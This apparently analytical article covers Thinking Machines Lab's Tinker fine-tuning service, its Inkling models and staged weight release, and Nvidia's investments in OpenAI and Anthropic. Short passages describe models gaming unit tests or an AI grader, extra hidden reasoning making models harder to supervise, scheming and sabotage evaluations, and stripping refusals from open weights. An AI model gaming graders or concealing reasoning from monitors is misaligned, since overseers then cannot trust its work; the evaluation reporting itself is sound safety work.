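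Bridgewater then trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, on Tinker. The labels in its training data came from outside contractors and were often wrong, but having its own investors check them all would have cost too much. So Bridgewater trained a first model on those labels and sent the investors only the examples where its answer differed from the label. After this clean-up and a round of reinforcement learning, the final model reached 84.7 percent. It made 30 percent fewer errors than the best general model and cost 13.8 times less to run.

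The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* noted that this was the team's own evaluation. Thinking Machines Lab also published the study, in June 2026, and uses it in its marketing. The result is still believable, because the correct answers depend on what Bridgewater's investors find interesting, and no general model could have learned that from public text.

The same month, Tinker retired its versions of Qwen3-235B, so customers could no longer train or run them there. A company that builds on the service needs to download its model or be ready to train a new one.

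Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service's product page, names more than a dozen other users. The results in the table come from the customers themselves.

| Customer | Use | Model it trained | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | Searching a company's documents | Nvidia Nemotron 3 Nano | About half the delay, at similar quality |
| Chroma | Finding evidence in many documents | gpt-oss-20b | Slightly less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about a twentieth of the cost |
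| Exa | Answering questions by web search | Qwen3-4B | Accuracy up from 50.0% to 83.9% |
| Krea | Writing detailed prompts for images | Qwen3.8-27B | Matched Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90% of cases, at a tenth of the cost |
| Mercor | Testing practice tasks for AI agents | Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | Tasks solved up from 11.5% to 22.9% |
| Architect Labs | Writing code for chip designs | Kimi K2.5 | Correct answers up from 48.4% to 54.5% |

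Axiom Math used Tinker to train a system that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Researchers at MIT and Stanford have used Tinker for experiments. Many of the commercial customers wanted a small model that does one job about as well as a large one, for much less money. These examples come from Thinking Machines' own page, which naturally features successes and doesn't list what any of these customers spend.

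### Competitors

Other companies now sell services that work almost the same way. Fireworks AI has customers install Tinker's software library and then assigns GPUs to each training job. Baseten offers calls with the same names as Tinker's, including `forward_backward` and `optim_step`. Together AI's *API Reference* lists them too, for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers LoRA training without copying Tinker's interface, and also lets one base model serve many adapters.

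The copying reflects well on Tinker's design, but it makes customers easier to lose. A customer who has written a training program for Tinker can probably move it to a competitor with modest changes, which limits how much the lab can charge.

Customers with their own GPUs can avoid paying for a fine-tuning service. AgentScope's *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)* describes TuFT, a system that runs Tinker programs on local machines. Its developers tested it on two Nvidia A100 chips. Two chips are enough for a small model, and Huynh found Tinker expensive for models that size. A trillion-parameter model needs far more hardware, and few companies train often enough to keep it in use.

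Nvidia has less to lose from this competition than the lab's other shareholders. A customer that leaves Tinker for a competitor or its own cluster will probably still train on Nvidia chips, so Nvidia would lose some of the value of its shares but few of its chip sales.

A more serious problem could be general models improving fast enough to make fine-tuning unnecessary. Axios reported in July that the lab was focusing on customization rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, so it depends on customers continuing to want their own models. Some of the advantages listed on its product page are already small. For example, Architect Labs' trained model only matched Claude Opus 4.6, a general model that needed no special training, and developers have since released stronger models.

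Bridgewater saw little sign of this in its own tests, where GPT-5.4 cost 43 percent more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. But two versions of one model are limited evidence, and one good release could erase a lead of 6.5 percentage points. The difference in running costs should last longer, since a small model that does one task needs less compute than a large general-purpose one.

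Customers who fine-tune can also benefit from better models, as long as new open models keep appearing. The expensive part of Bridgewater's work was getting its investors' judgments, which it can reuse. Fine-tuning a newer open model would then cost little more than the tokens and some engineers' time.

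## The Inkling models and the November 2026 coding update

Thinking Machines Lab began releasing its own open models in July 2026, so Tinker no longer depends entirely on other developers' models. The lab had released four by the end of November.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Input | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | Text, images, audio | At release |
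| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | Text, images, audio | At release |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | Text, images | Between 7 and 24 November |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | Text, images | At release |

All four are Mixture-of-Experts models. The total number of parameters mostly determines how much memory such a model needs, and the number of active parameters determines how much computation each token takes. Inkling 2 Small is more than twice the size of Inkling-Small.

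### The two July models

Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to the company's *Inkling* (2026). Axios reported that the company also used data generated by other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase.

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of calculation in pretraining:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

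A GPU that sustains 10^15 operations a second, roughly 40 percent of a Blackwell chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision, would need about 3.1 million hours for this. The roughly 256,000 GPUs in a gigawatt Vera Rubin site could finish it in about 12 hours, even if each ran only at that speed. The estimate is rough and leaves out failed runs and experiments, but the lab clearly needed far less than a gigawatt to build Inkling.

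Inkling-Small started training later than Inkling, on Nvidia's GB300 systems and with an improved mix of training data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes two further steps. The first was on-policy distillation, in which the small model generated answers and learned to match the probabilities that Inkling gave to each token. The second was two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Inkling-Small then scored 31.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, compared with 29.7 percent for Inkling, although Inkling still had broader factual knowledge.

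The lab published less about its data than about its methods. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found that the model card was much shorter than those of other American labs and that the separate document on training data contained almost nothing of interest.

### What the coding update was

Some accounts of the November funding round mention a new version of Tinker with better coding. This is almost certainly Inkling 2 Small, a model the company released on 5 November, the day Business Insider reported the round. The company at first offered it only through Tinker. 孙 (2026), in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*, covered both events and described the release as a model. Tinker trains and runs models but doesn't write code itself, so a writer summarizing the news could easily confuse the service with the new model.

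### How the lab trained Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the improvement to changes at every stage of training, including more efficient pretraining and one large, unified run of reinforcement learning. "Unified" apparently means that the model was trained on different kinds of work in the same run. A model trained on one skill after another can lose some of the first while learning the second.

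For coding, the lab trained the model on hundreds of thousands of long tasks in several agent harnesses, the programs that let a model open files, run commands and see the results. A model trained in only one harness may do badly in the one a customer uses. The lab also varied how the harnesses shortened the record of earlier steps, which they must do when the record grows longer than the model can handle at once. According to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small*, that limit was 256,000 tokens in the reinforcement learning run.

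Labs usually score coding tasks with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right output. A model can learn to pass them with code that is badly written or works only for the cases tested. On many tasks, Thinking Machines therefore added an AI agent as a grader to examine how the model had approached the problem. This probably reduces careless work, though a model can also learn to produce work that only looks careful to the grader.

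Unconfirmed figures put the run at more than 17 million rollouts in nine days on 2,048 GPUs. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, so the model would have finished about 22 every second. The GPU time is easy to calculate:

2,048 GPUs × 9 days × 24 hours ≈ 442,000 GPU-hours

Renting a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems for about $13 billion a year works out to roughly $5.80 per GPU-hour. The final reinforcement learning run would have used less than 1 percent of the GPUs in a gigawatt site and, at that rate, cost about $2.6 million. If these figures are right, the run was a minor expense for a company raising $5 billion, though the experiments that led to it probably cost far more.

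Before the launch, the lab tested early versions on real coding work through OpenCode, an open coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha.

### The coding results

The comparison models in the table come from Chinese developers, except Meta's Muse Spark Open. A dash means the lab gave no score.

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Muse Spark Open | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
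| FrontierCode v2.0 | 25.4% | 14.2% | 28.5% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.1% | 63.4% | 77.0% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
| SWEBench Pro v2 (Hard) | 86.3% | – | – | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Vibe Code Bench v1.1 | 81.6% | 30.8% | 87.7% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| PostTrainBench v1.2 | 31.9% | 36.8% | 30.5% | – | 31.5% |
| Terminal Bench Science v0.1 | 5.7% | 4.8% | 12.9% | 1.9% | 8.1% |

Inkling 2 Small came second on four of the six tests and third on the other two. DeepSeek's model, which is in a similar size class, beat it on four. Kimi K3 beat it on three, and GLM-5.3-Flash beat it on PostTrainBench, which measures how well a model can train other models. Inkling 2 Small beat Muse Spark Open, the only American competitor in the table, on every test where both had a score.

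The lab also tested models on 69 problems that involved speeding up GPU programs, with ten hours for each attempt. Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 over four attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63, Kimi K3.1 Pro 60.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 60. DeepSeek's model solved one more than Inkling 2 Small.

박 (2026) pointed out on a Korean developers' forum, in *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저*, that the model card gives 17 results the announcement leaves out. Two are weaker coding scores. The model got 13.1 percent on Terminal Bench v4.0, which tests command-line work, and 82.2 percent on SWEBench Verified, an older bug-fixing test. GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek's model did better on both. Inkling-Small had already passed 80 percent on SWEBench Verified in July, so the new model improved on it only slightly.

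*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, found similarly uneven results. Inkling 2 Small outscored Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its medium setting on FrontierCode, 25 percent to 11 percent, but trailed it on Terminal Bench, 13 percent to 30 percent. Inkling-Small had scored 5 percent on FrontierCode, so the November release was a real advance in coding for the lab, though it didn't put the lab ahead of its Chinese competitors.

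Some of the gain comes from longer reasoning. In the firm's tests, the new model writes about 150,000 tokens per task, four times as many as Inkling-Small, and each task costs $1.18, up from $0.20. It is still much cheaper than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has the same overall score and costs $7.77 per task.

According to 박, the lab lists the new model's lack of audio input as a limitation. Both July models accept audio. The first generation fed pieces of images and sound almost directly into the main model. The new one has a separate 292-million-parameter component for images and none for sound, and the company has not explained the change. 박 also found that the new model splits the same Korean text into about 31 percent more tokens than Inkling-Small, so comparing list prices understates what Korean customers pay for the new model.

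### Why the index score seemed to fall

In July, Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 in November, which looks like a large step backwards.

The two scores come from different versions of the index. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reported a summer score of 40 for Inkling-Small. On version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis used in November, the same model scores 13. The model had not changed, so the 27-point drop must come from the new tests and how the firm combines them.

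Inkling 2 Small therefore scored 18 points higher than Inkling-Small on the November version. Inkling led Inkling-Small by only one point in the summer, so it would probably also score far below 31 now, though the new tests may not suit the two models equally.

Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the lab released the weights. 孙 noted that it would still be well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open model with a score of 46. The result is respectable for a lab raising money at a $40 billion valuation, but Inkling 2 Small is not a frontier model.

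### A model for customers to change

The lab's customers may care more about how well a model learns their own task. In one experiment, the lab trained several models to analyse investments using public earnings calls. Inkling 2 Small needed 75 training steps to reach the level that Inkling-Small reached after 200, and it finished higher. The lab gave each model the same data and training method, looked for the best learning rate for each, and averaged three runs of each Inkling model. The comparison was fairly careful, but it covers only one task, which the lab chose.

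Inkling 2 Small can also do some of the fine-tuning work itself. 孙 reports that in another demonstration it wrote an evaluation, prepared data, compared training methods and corrected mistakes while fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The process took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and reduced the trained model's prediction error on new data by about 15 percent. If a model can do this reliably, a company without machine-learning engineers could become a Tinker customer.

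Inkling 2 Mini is meant for running on a personal computer. It needs about 20 gigabytes of memory and works on a good laptop without an internet connection. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) explains that each token passes through the middle layers three times, so a small set of parameters does more reasoning. The repeated passes don't help the model remember more facts. It solved 48.2 percent of the DeepSWE coding tasks, the best result for an open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Inkling 2 Small solved 72.1 percent.

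They could make the model harder to supervise, because it can do more reasoning without writing it down. The lab tested this on a related research model. With one pass and no written reasoning, the model could solve problems that take a person about 16 seconds. With three passes, this rose to 37 seconds. Its written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable, and the model did not become more likely to sabotage tasks.

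### Why the weights stayed closed at first

The lab released both July models with their weights but launched Inkling 2 Small without them. Customers could use and fine-tune it on Tinker but could not download it or their fine-tuned versions. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside testers had finished their safety work, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

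Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that a company should widen access in stages and check for problems at each one, because it can't take weights back after people have downloaded them. A service like Tinker is useful as a middle stage because customers can train the model on their own data while the lab watches for misuse and can cut off access. Early access also gives people who defend computer systems time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download the same model.

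Outsiders have proposed similar systems. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for matching release conditions to a model's risk and perhaps limiting some future weights to approved users.

The main objection is that these protections end when the weights become public. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train that behaviour away, and nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer. The company acknowledges that "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard". RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Mini*, a hardware guide last updated on 21 November, one day after the lab released the model, already lists a public version with its refusals removed.

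The lab's answer is to test what a model can do without its safeguards. For the July models, its researchers trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The versions were no more capable than open models that people could already download. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
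- Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested knowledge of dangerous weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

None of them found that Inkling would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open models.

This is a good argument for releasing Inkling, which wasn't the most capable open model. It gets weaker if every developer uses it, because each release then raises the level of risk against which the next one is compared. It also won't help a lab whose model is the strongest available, and Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that its approach must change as its models get closer to the frontier. One possible solution is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, so that stripping a model's safeguards exposes less of it. The company considers this promising but unproven,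 since a capable model might work out the missing knowledge.

The closed stage for Inkling 2 Small was short: the weights became public within 19 days of the launch, possibly in the week of 9 November as planned. On 7 November 박 found no weights on Hugging Face, the site where developers usually publish them. By 24 November users were running the model on their own machines, and RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small* listed 13 speed measurements. A few days or weeks is enough to find obvious misuse, but defenders would struggle to repair much in that time. The lab announced its timetable before the outside tests were complete, so it evidently expected the model to pass.

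### Why free models can serve the business

Thinking Machines Lab earns nothing when someone downloads Inkling and runs it elsewhere. But a free model can bring in customers for Tinker, since few companies that like Inkling own the hardware to fine-tune it. Customers are also safer building on a model they can keep if Tinker raises its prices or closes.

With its own models, the lab also depends less on Chinese developers, which make many of the strongest models on Tinker. Some Western companies and public bodies avoid Chinese models, so the best open model from elsewhere is valuable to them even if Kimi scores higher.

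The licence is a risk for the lab because it gives competitors the same rights as customers. Another cloud company can offer Inkling, sell fine-tuning for it and keep all the revenue. The staged release was a safety policy, but it also helped the lab commercially by giving Tinker a short period without this competition. After that, the lab has to win customers on price and service, or by knowing its own model better than anyone else.

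Nvidia is in an easier position because users of a free model still have to pay for the chips that run it. Nvidia's *Inkling NVFP4* gives instructions for running Inkling on eight of the company's B200 GPUs. NVFP4, Nvidia's compressed number format, reduces Inkling's weights to about 592 gigabytes, from the 1,950 gigabytes they would take up at two bytes per parameter. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) offers the models with ready-made settings.

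These users can also choose hardware from Nvidia's competitors. At Inkling's launch, LMSYS's software for running models also supported AMD's chips, but only with the uncompressed version, which takes more than three times as much memory as the compressed one (LMSYS, 2026). This advantage for Nvidia may disappear as the software improves. The fastest home computer in RigBase's list for Inkling 2 Small is an Apple machine.

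Nvidia benefits when people run any popular open model on its chips, including Chinese models, even if it owns no shares in the developer. Investing makes more sense as a way to keep an American supplier of open models in business, which is also a plausible reason for Nvidia's investments in other open-model developers.

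## Nvidia and OpenAI: from a $100 billion plan to a share purchase

Nvidia's largest investment in an AI developer went to OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, so support for open models can't explain it. The two companies first planned an investment of up to $100 billion that would grow as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, but they never signed a final agreement. In early 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead. In August Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus that OpenAI will fill with Nvidia's chips.

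### The letter of intent

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, which is usually non-binding (Nvidia, 2025). OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, starting with Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". OpenAI would treat Nvidia as a preferred supplier but could still use others, and the companies would coordinate their future hardware and software plans. They expected to settle the details within weeks.

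The planned $100 billion for 10 gigawatts averaged $10 billion per gigawatt. Reuters reported at the time that the first instalment would also be $10 billion, and that Nvidia would pay it once OpenAI had signed a definitive agreement to buy the systems. OpenAI would pay for the chips in cash, and Nvidia would receive shares without control of the company. According to CNBC, Nvidia would buy each batch of shares at OpenAI's valuation at the time of each purchase, so the stake it would get for the full $100 billion depended on future valuations.

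### What the instalments would have done

Under the staged plan, OpenAI would have received most of Nvidia's money only by installing more of Nvidia's systems. A company that sells shares without such a condition can spend the cash on anything, including another maker's chips.

The table compares the staged plan with a single $30 billion share purchase. It uses Nvidia's estimate of about $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt of Vera Rubin and assumes that Nvidia invests $10 billion per gigawatt. If Nvidia had paid the first instalment at signing, its total investment at a given point would have been up to $10 billion higher than the table shows.

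| Capacity deployed | Nvidia's sales | Investment under the staged plan | Staged investment as a share of sales | $30 billion share purchase as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | – | No sales to compare |
| 1 gigawatt | $40 billion | $10 billion | 25% | 75% |
| 3 gigawatts | $120 billion | $30 billion | 25% | 25% |
| 10 gigawatts | $400 billion | $100 billion | 25% | 7.5% |

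Under the staged plan, Nvidia would have invested $10 billion in OpenAI for each gigawatt OpenAI built, equal to a quarter of Nvidia's sales to the company. It would still have kept about $20 billion of its gross profit on each gigawatt. With a single share purchase, Nvidia does very well if OpenAI deploys 10 gigawatts but has no way to get its money back if OpenAI deploys none.

The instalments would also have given OpenAI a reason to choose Nvidia's chips. If it had filled its fourth gigawatt with another maker's hardware, it would have lost $10 billion of investment, or at least had to wait for it. OpenAI would have had to give Nvidia shares in return for the money, so the investment wasn't quite equivalent to a 25 percent discount. But OpenAI has to keep raising money, so a buyer already committed to its shares is valuable.

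If a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, Nvidia's instalment would have covered a fifth of it, and OpenAI would have needed about $40 billion from other sources.

### Five months without a contract

The details took much longer than a few weeks. Fortune (2025) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, acknowledged in December 2025 that the companies still had no definitive agreement. Nvidia had also warned in its quarterly filing that it might never complete the investment.

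At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had broken down after some people inside Nvidia expressed concerns about the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was asked about it in Taipei that weekend and said, "It was never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion, and that Nvidia would "invest one step at a time".

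Huang was right that the letter did not bind Nvidia. But Nvidia had announced in its own press release that it intended to invest $100 billion, so investors had good reason to take the figure seriously.

He called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense". In another article, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that Nvidia would "absolutely" join OpenAI's current funding round and that the investment would probably be Nvidia's largest ever. Asked whether that meant $100 billion, he replied, "No, no, nothing like that."

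### The $30 billion share purchase

On 19 February the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion in OpenAI in place of the $100 billion plan. Reuters' *Nvidia $30 Billion OpenAI Investment to Replace Larger Long-Term Deal* (2026) relayed the report and put OpenAI's valuation at about $830 billion, while Mishra's *Nvidia Pivots To $30 Billion Direct Stake In OpenAI* (2026) put it at $730 billion. The figures are consistent because the lower one is the pre-money valuation and OpenAI was then seeking up to $100 billion in new funding.

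OpenAI announced the investment on 27 February, along with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, for a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Nvidia's $30 billion therefore bought about 3.5 percent of the company. The purchase was larger than Nvidia's entire portfolio of private companies, which it carried at $22.3 billion in January.

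Mishra reported that the new investment did not depend on the 10-gigawatt milestones, which is the main difference from the letter of intent. OpenAI could keep the money even if it installed no more Nvidia chips, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped OpenAI would remain a "gigantic customer".

Nvidia apparently did not pay the whole $30 billion at once. In its filing for the three months to 26 April 2026, it reported investing $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds. Even if all of that had gone to OpenAI, $11.4 billion would still have been outstanding. Nvidia also had $27 billion of investment commitments, which it expected to pay during the rest of its fiscal year, "subject to certain contingencies". It did not explain the contingencies in that note or say how much of the money was for OpenAI. The payments could have had fixed dates, which would be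 normal for such a large purchase, or conditions that neither company has described in public.

The share purchase limited Nvidia's investment to less than a third of the original maximum and let it buy at an earlier, lower price. An investment of $10 billion buys about 1.2 percent of OpenAI at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, but only 0.8 percent at the $1.25 trillion that investors were reportedly paying in November. Under the staged plan, Nvidia would have bought most of its shares at later prices like the November one. But the share purchase also meant Nvidia gave up the right to stop paying if OpenAI stopped building.

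### Whether Nvidia would invest again

Huang said at a Morgan Stanley conference on 4 March 2026 that the $30 billion "might be the last time" Nvidia invested in OpenAI, because OpenAI was likely to go public. He also said that the $100 billion investment would probably not happen.

Nvidia could still buy more OpenAI shares after a stock-market listing. Its April filing lists about $39 billion of shares and related securities in companies that were already public. Huang more likely meant that OpenAI would need Nvidia less once it could raise money on the stock market. He also said "might", which left him room to change his mind.

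His remarks matter less now that Kress runs the company, though she has also defended its investments in partners. Fortune (2026) reported that in August she called them low-risk and high-reward. By then Nvidia had announced nearly $50 billion of investments in leading AI labs, about three-fifths of it in OpenAI.

### What became of the ten gigawatts

The 10-gigawatt target remained after the investment plan ended, but it is now spread across several agreements. With the February funding, OpenAI said it would use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, 3 for running models and 2 for training on Vera Rubin. In August, OpenAI agreed to lease the Ohio campus, in Pike County, from the SoftBank-owned developer SB Energy. Nvidia secured an initial 4.25 gigawatts there, with an option on another 3.75 (Nvidia, 2026).

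Nvidia's plans with OpenAI could total roughly 16 gigawatts if it uses that option, according to Webull. Without the option, the total would be about 12 gigawatts, still above the original target. Nvidia estimated that 16 gigawatts could generate about $600 billion in system sales through 2030. This works out to $37.5 billion per gigawatt, close to its usual estimate for Vera Rubin.

These are still plans, and they appear to be behind schedule. The letter of intent called for the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. Nvidia announced on 17 November that its Vera Rubin racks had shipped, but a gigawatt takes about 3,500 of them, and a customer can hardly install that many in the six weeks left in the year. The Ohio campus won't begin operating until 2028.

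### A guarantee that grows with construction

Nvidia's support for the Ohio campus is much larger than its share purchase, but most of it is a guarantee. The company had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion and settled on a maximum of $105 billion, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal and CNBC. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in SB Energy some months earlier, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026). OpenAI therefore owns part of its future landlord, and Nvidia, which supplies its chips, will too.

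The guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). In a typical guarantee of this kind, the guarantor promises that a property will be worth at least a certain amount at an agreed time. If that amount is $8 billion, the tenant leaves, and the owner can sell the building for only $5 billion, the guarantor pays the $3 billion difference. Lenders will accept a riskier tenant on these terms because they can recover more of their money from the building.

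OpenAI is a riskier tenant than its size suggests. According to reports that Deutscher cites, its chip and data-centre commitments had passed $665 billion in July, and its annualised revenue was $50 billion by the end of September. At about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, the estimate used above for a fully equipped Vera Rubin site, 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $55 billion a year, which is more than that revenue. OpenAI has until 2028 to grow, and the campus will open in phases, but a cautious lender would still want a second company to back the deal.

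In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's systems for the 20 years of OpenAI's leases, "subject to limited exceptions", in Kress's words as quoted by Jon Peddie Research. The letter of intent did not give Nvidia this exclusivity. OpenAI has designed its own chip with Broadcom for running models, and under these terms it will presumably have to install most of those chips elsewhere. Twenty years is long enough to replace the systems several times. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the first set alone would bring Nvidia $170 billion.

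Nvidia doesn't need the campus to sell its current chips. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), management expected growth of about 70 percent the following year and said a supply shortage would keep it from growing faster. The guarantee is more useful for securing sales after 2028, when supply may have caught up with demand and OpenAI will have more chips to choose from.

By 25 October Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The most it could owe under all of them had reached $118 billion, including the $105 billion for Ohio, but Nvidia takes on this risk gradually as developers build the sites. As in the 2025 plan, Nvidia's support grows with the capacity built for its systems, but under the guarantees it pays only if something goes wrong.

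That makes the guarantee cheaper than the original plan if OpenAI succeeds, and possibly much more expensive if it fails. Under the staged plan, Nvidia could have stopped investing when OpenAI ran into trouble. Under the guarantee, Nvidia would have to pay then, when its shares in OpenAI would also be losing value. Nvidia could reduce its losses by finding another tenant that wants its chips, unless the whole industry is in trouble.

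### OpenAI's autumn funding

OpenAI received the $11 billion it raised at the $1.25 trillion valuation on 6 November 2026, and could raise up to $9 billion more in the same round. Bloomberg's sources did not name the investors, according to Deutscher. He lists Microsoft as a possible participant and mentions Nvidia only as an investor in the March round. There is no public evidence that Nvidia took part. Its absence would fit what Huang said in March, but Nvidia could have bought shares without disclosing it.

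The round helps Nvidia even if Nvidia bought no shares in it. At the new price, the shares Nvidia agreed to buy for $30 billion would be worth roughly $44 billion, if OpenAI has issued few other shares since March. Nvidia records private shares at cost and adjusts their value when it can observe a new price, so it may report a gain for the quarter that includes November. It can't easily turn that gain into cash until OpenAI goes public, which OpenAI plans to do in 2027.

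### Comparison with Thinking Machines Lab

Like the abandoned OpenAI plan, Nvidia's arrangement with Thinking Machines Lab combines an investment with a minimum amount of Vera Rubin capacity and joint engineering work. Neither announcement ruled out other suppliers. But Nvidia paid for its March 2026 shares in the lab without waiting for each gigawatt to be deployed. The reported $2.5 billion is a quarter of the $10 billion per gigawatt planned for OpenAI, although including Nvidia's earlier purchases would raise that proportion. It is unknown whether Nvidia would pay the new money in stages or make it depend on deployment.

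## Nvidia and Anthropic: investing in a customer with other chip suppliers

Anthropic depends less on Nvidia than most AI developers do, because it also runs its Claude models on chips designed by Google and Amazon. Nvidia promised in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and a year later it bought $10 billion of shares alongside the company's stock-market listing.

### The agreement of November 2025

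On 18 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of compute from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity. The hardware would be Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner, so Anthropic would use Nvidia's systems alongside Amazon's competing chips.

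| From | To | Amount | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Shares |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Shares |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion | Azure capacity running on Nvidia systems |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | Not disclosed | The systems for that capacity |

The two investments could cover half of the $30 billion Anthropic had promised to pay Microsoft in rent. Nvidia gets its money back only through Microsoft's hardware purchases, which are smaller than the rent. In the calculation above for a Vera Rubin site, about three-fifths of each rent payment goes towards the purchase price of the systems. Nvidia would therefore receive roughly $18 billion of the $30 billion, or less if Microsoft takes a large profit. At a 75 percent gross margin, Nvidia's gross profit would be nearly $14 billion, somewhat more than it had offered to invest.

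The $10 billion for up to one gigawatt is the same amount per gigawatt as in Nvidia's abandoned plan with OpenAI. But Anthropic's announcement did not make the investment depend on installing the systems.

The money mattered a good deal to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. That was less than Nvidia's maximum investment and less than a third of the Azure commitment.

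### From talks to a completed purchase

Reuters reported on 11 September 2026, US time, that Anthropic was in talks to bring Nvidia into its initial public offering (IPO) as an anchor investor, which commits to buy part of an offering before the company markets it widely. The Straits Times carried the full report as *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026). Two unnamed people described the talks, but only one said how much Nvidia might invest, which was up to $10 billion. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

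Nvidia invested the full $10 billion through a private sale that closed with Anthropic's IPO on 20 November. In that sale, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). All seven paid the public offering price of $83 a share. The IPO and private sale together raised $119.5 billion before fees, about 8 percent of it from Nvidia.

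The valuation was lower than the one in the September report. In *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated a valuation of about $1.1 trillion from the shares outstanding, and $1.5 trillion including shares that Anthropic may still issue to employees, Amazon and others.

In March, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's investment in OpenAI might be its last because OpenAI was likely to go public. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, but Nvidia still invested in it. Huang seems to have made the decision, since Anthropic named Nvidia as a buyer in a filing on 10 November, two days before he resigned. Perhaps he had meant only that a listed company no longer needs a supplier's money. That was true of Anthropic, which sold more than $90 billion of shares to the public that week.

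### How much Nvidia has paid in

The November purchase gave Nvidia 120,481,927 Class N shares, about 0.9 percent of the company. These shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters.

The size of Nvidia's earlier investment in Anthropic is harder to establish. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reports that Nvidia took part in the $30 billion round in February 2026 but doesn't give the amount it invested. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* adds that the round included "a portion" of the money Nvidia and Microsoft had promised in 2025.

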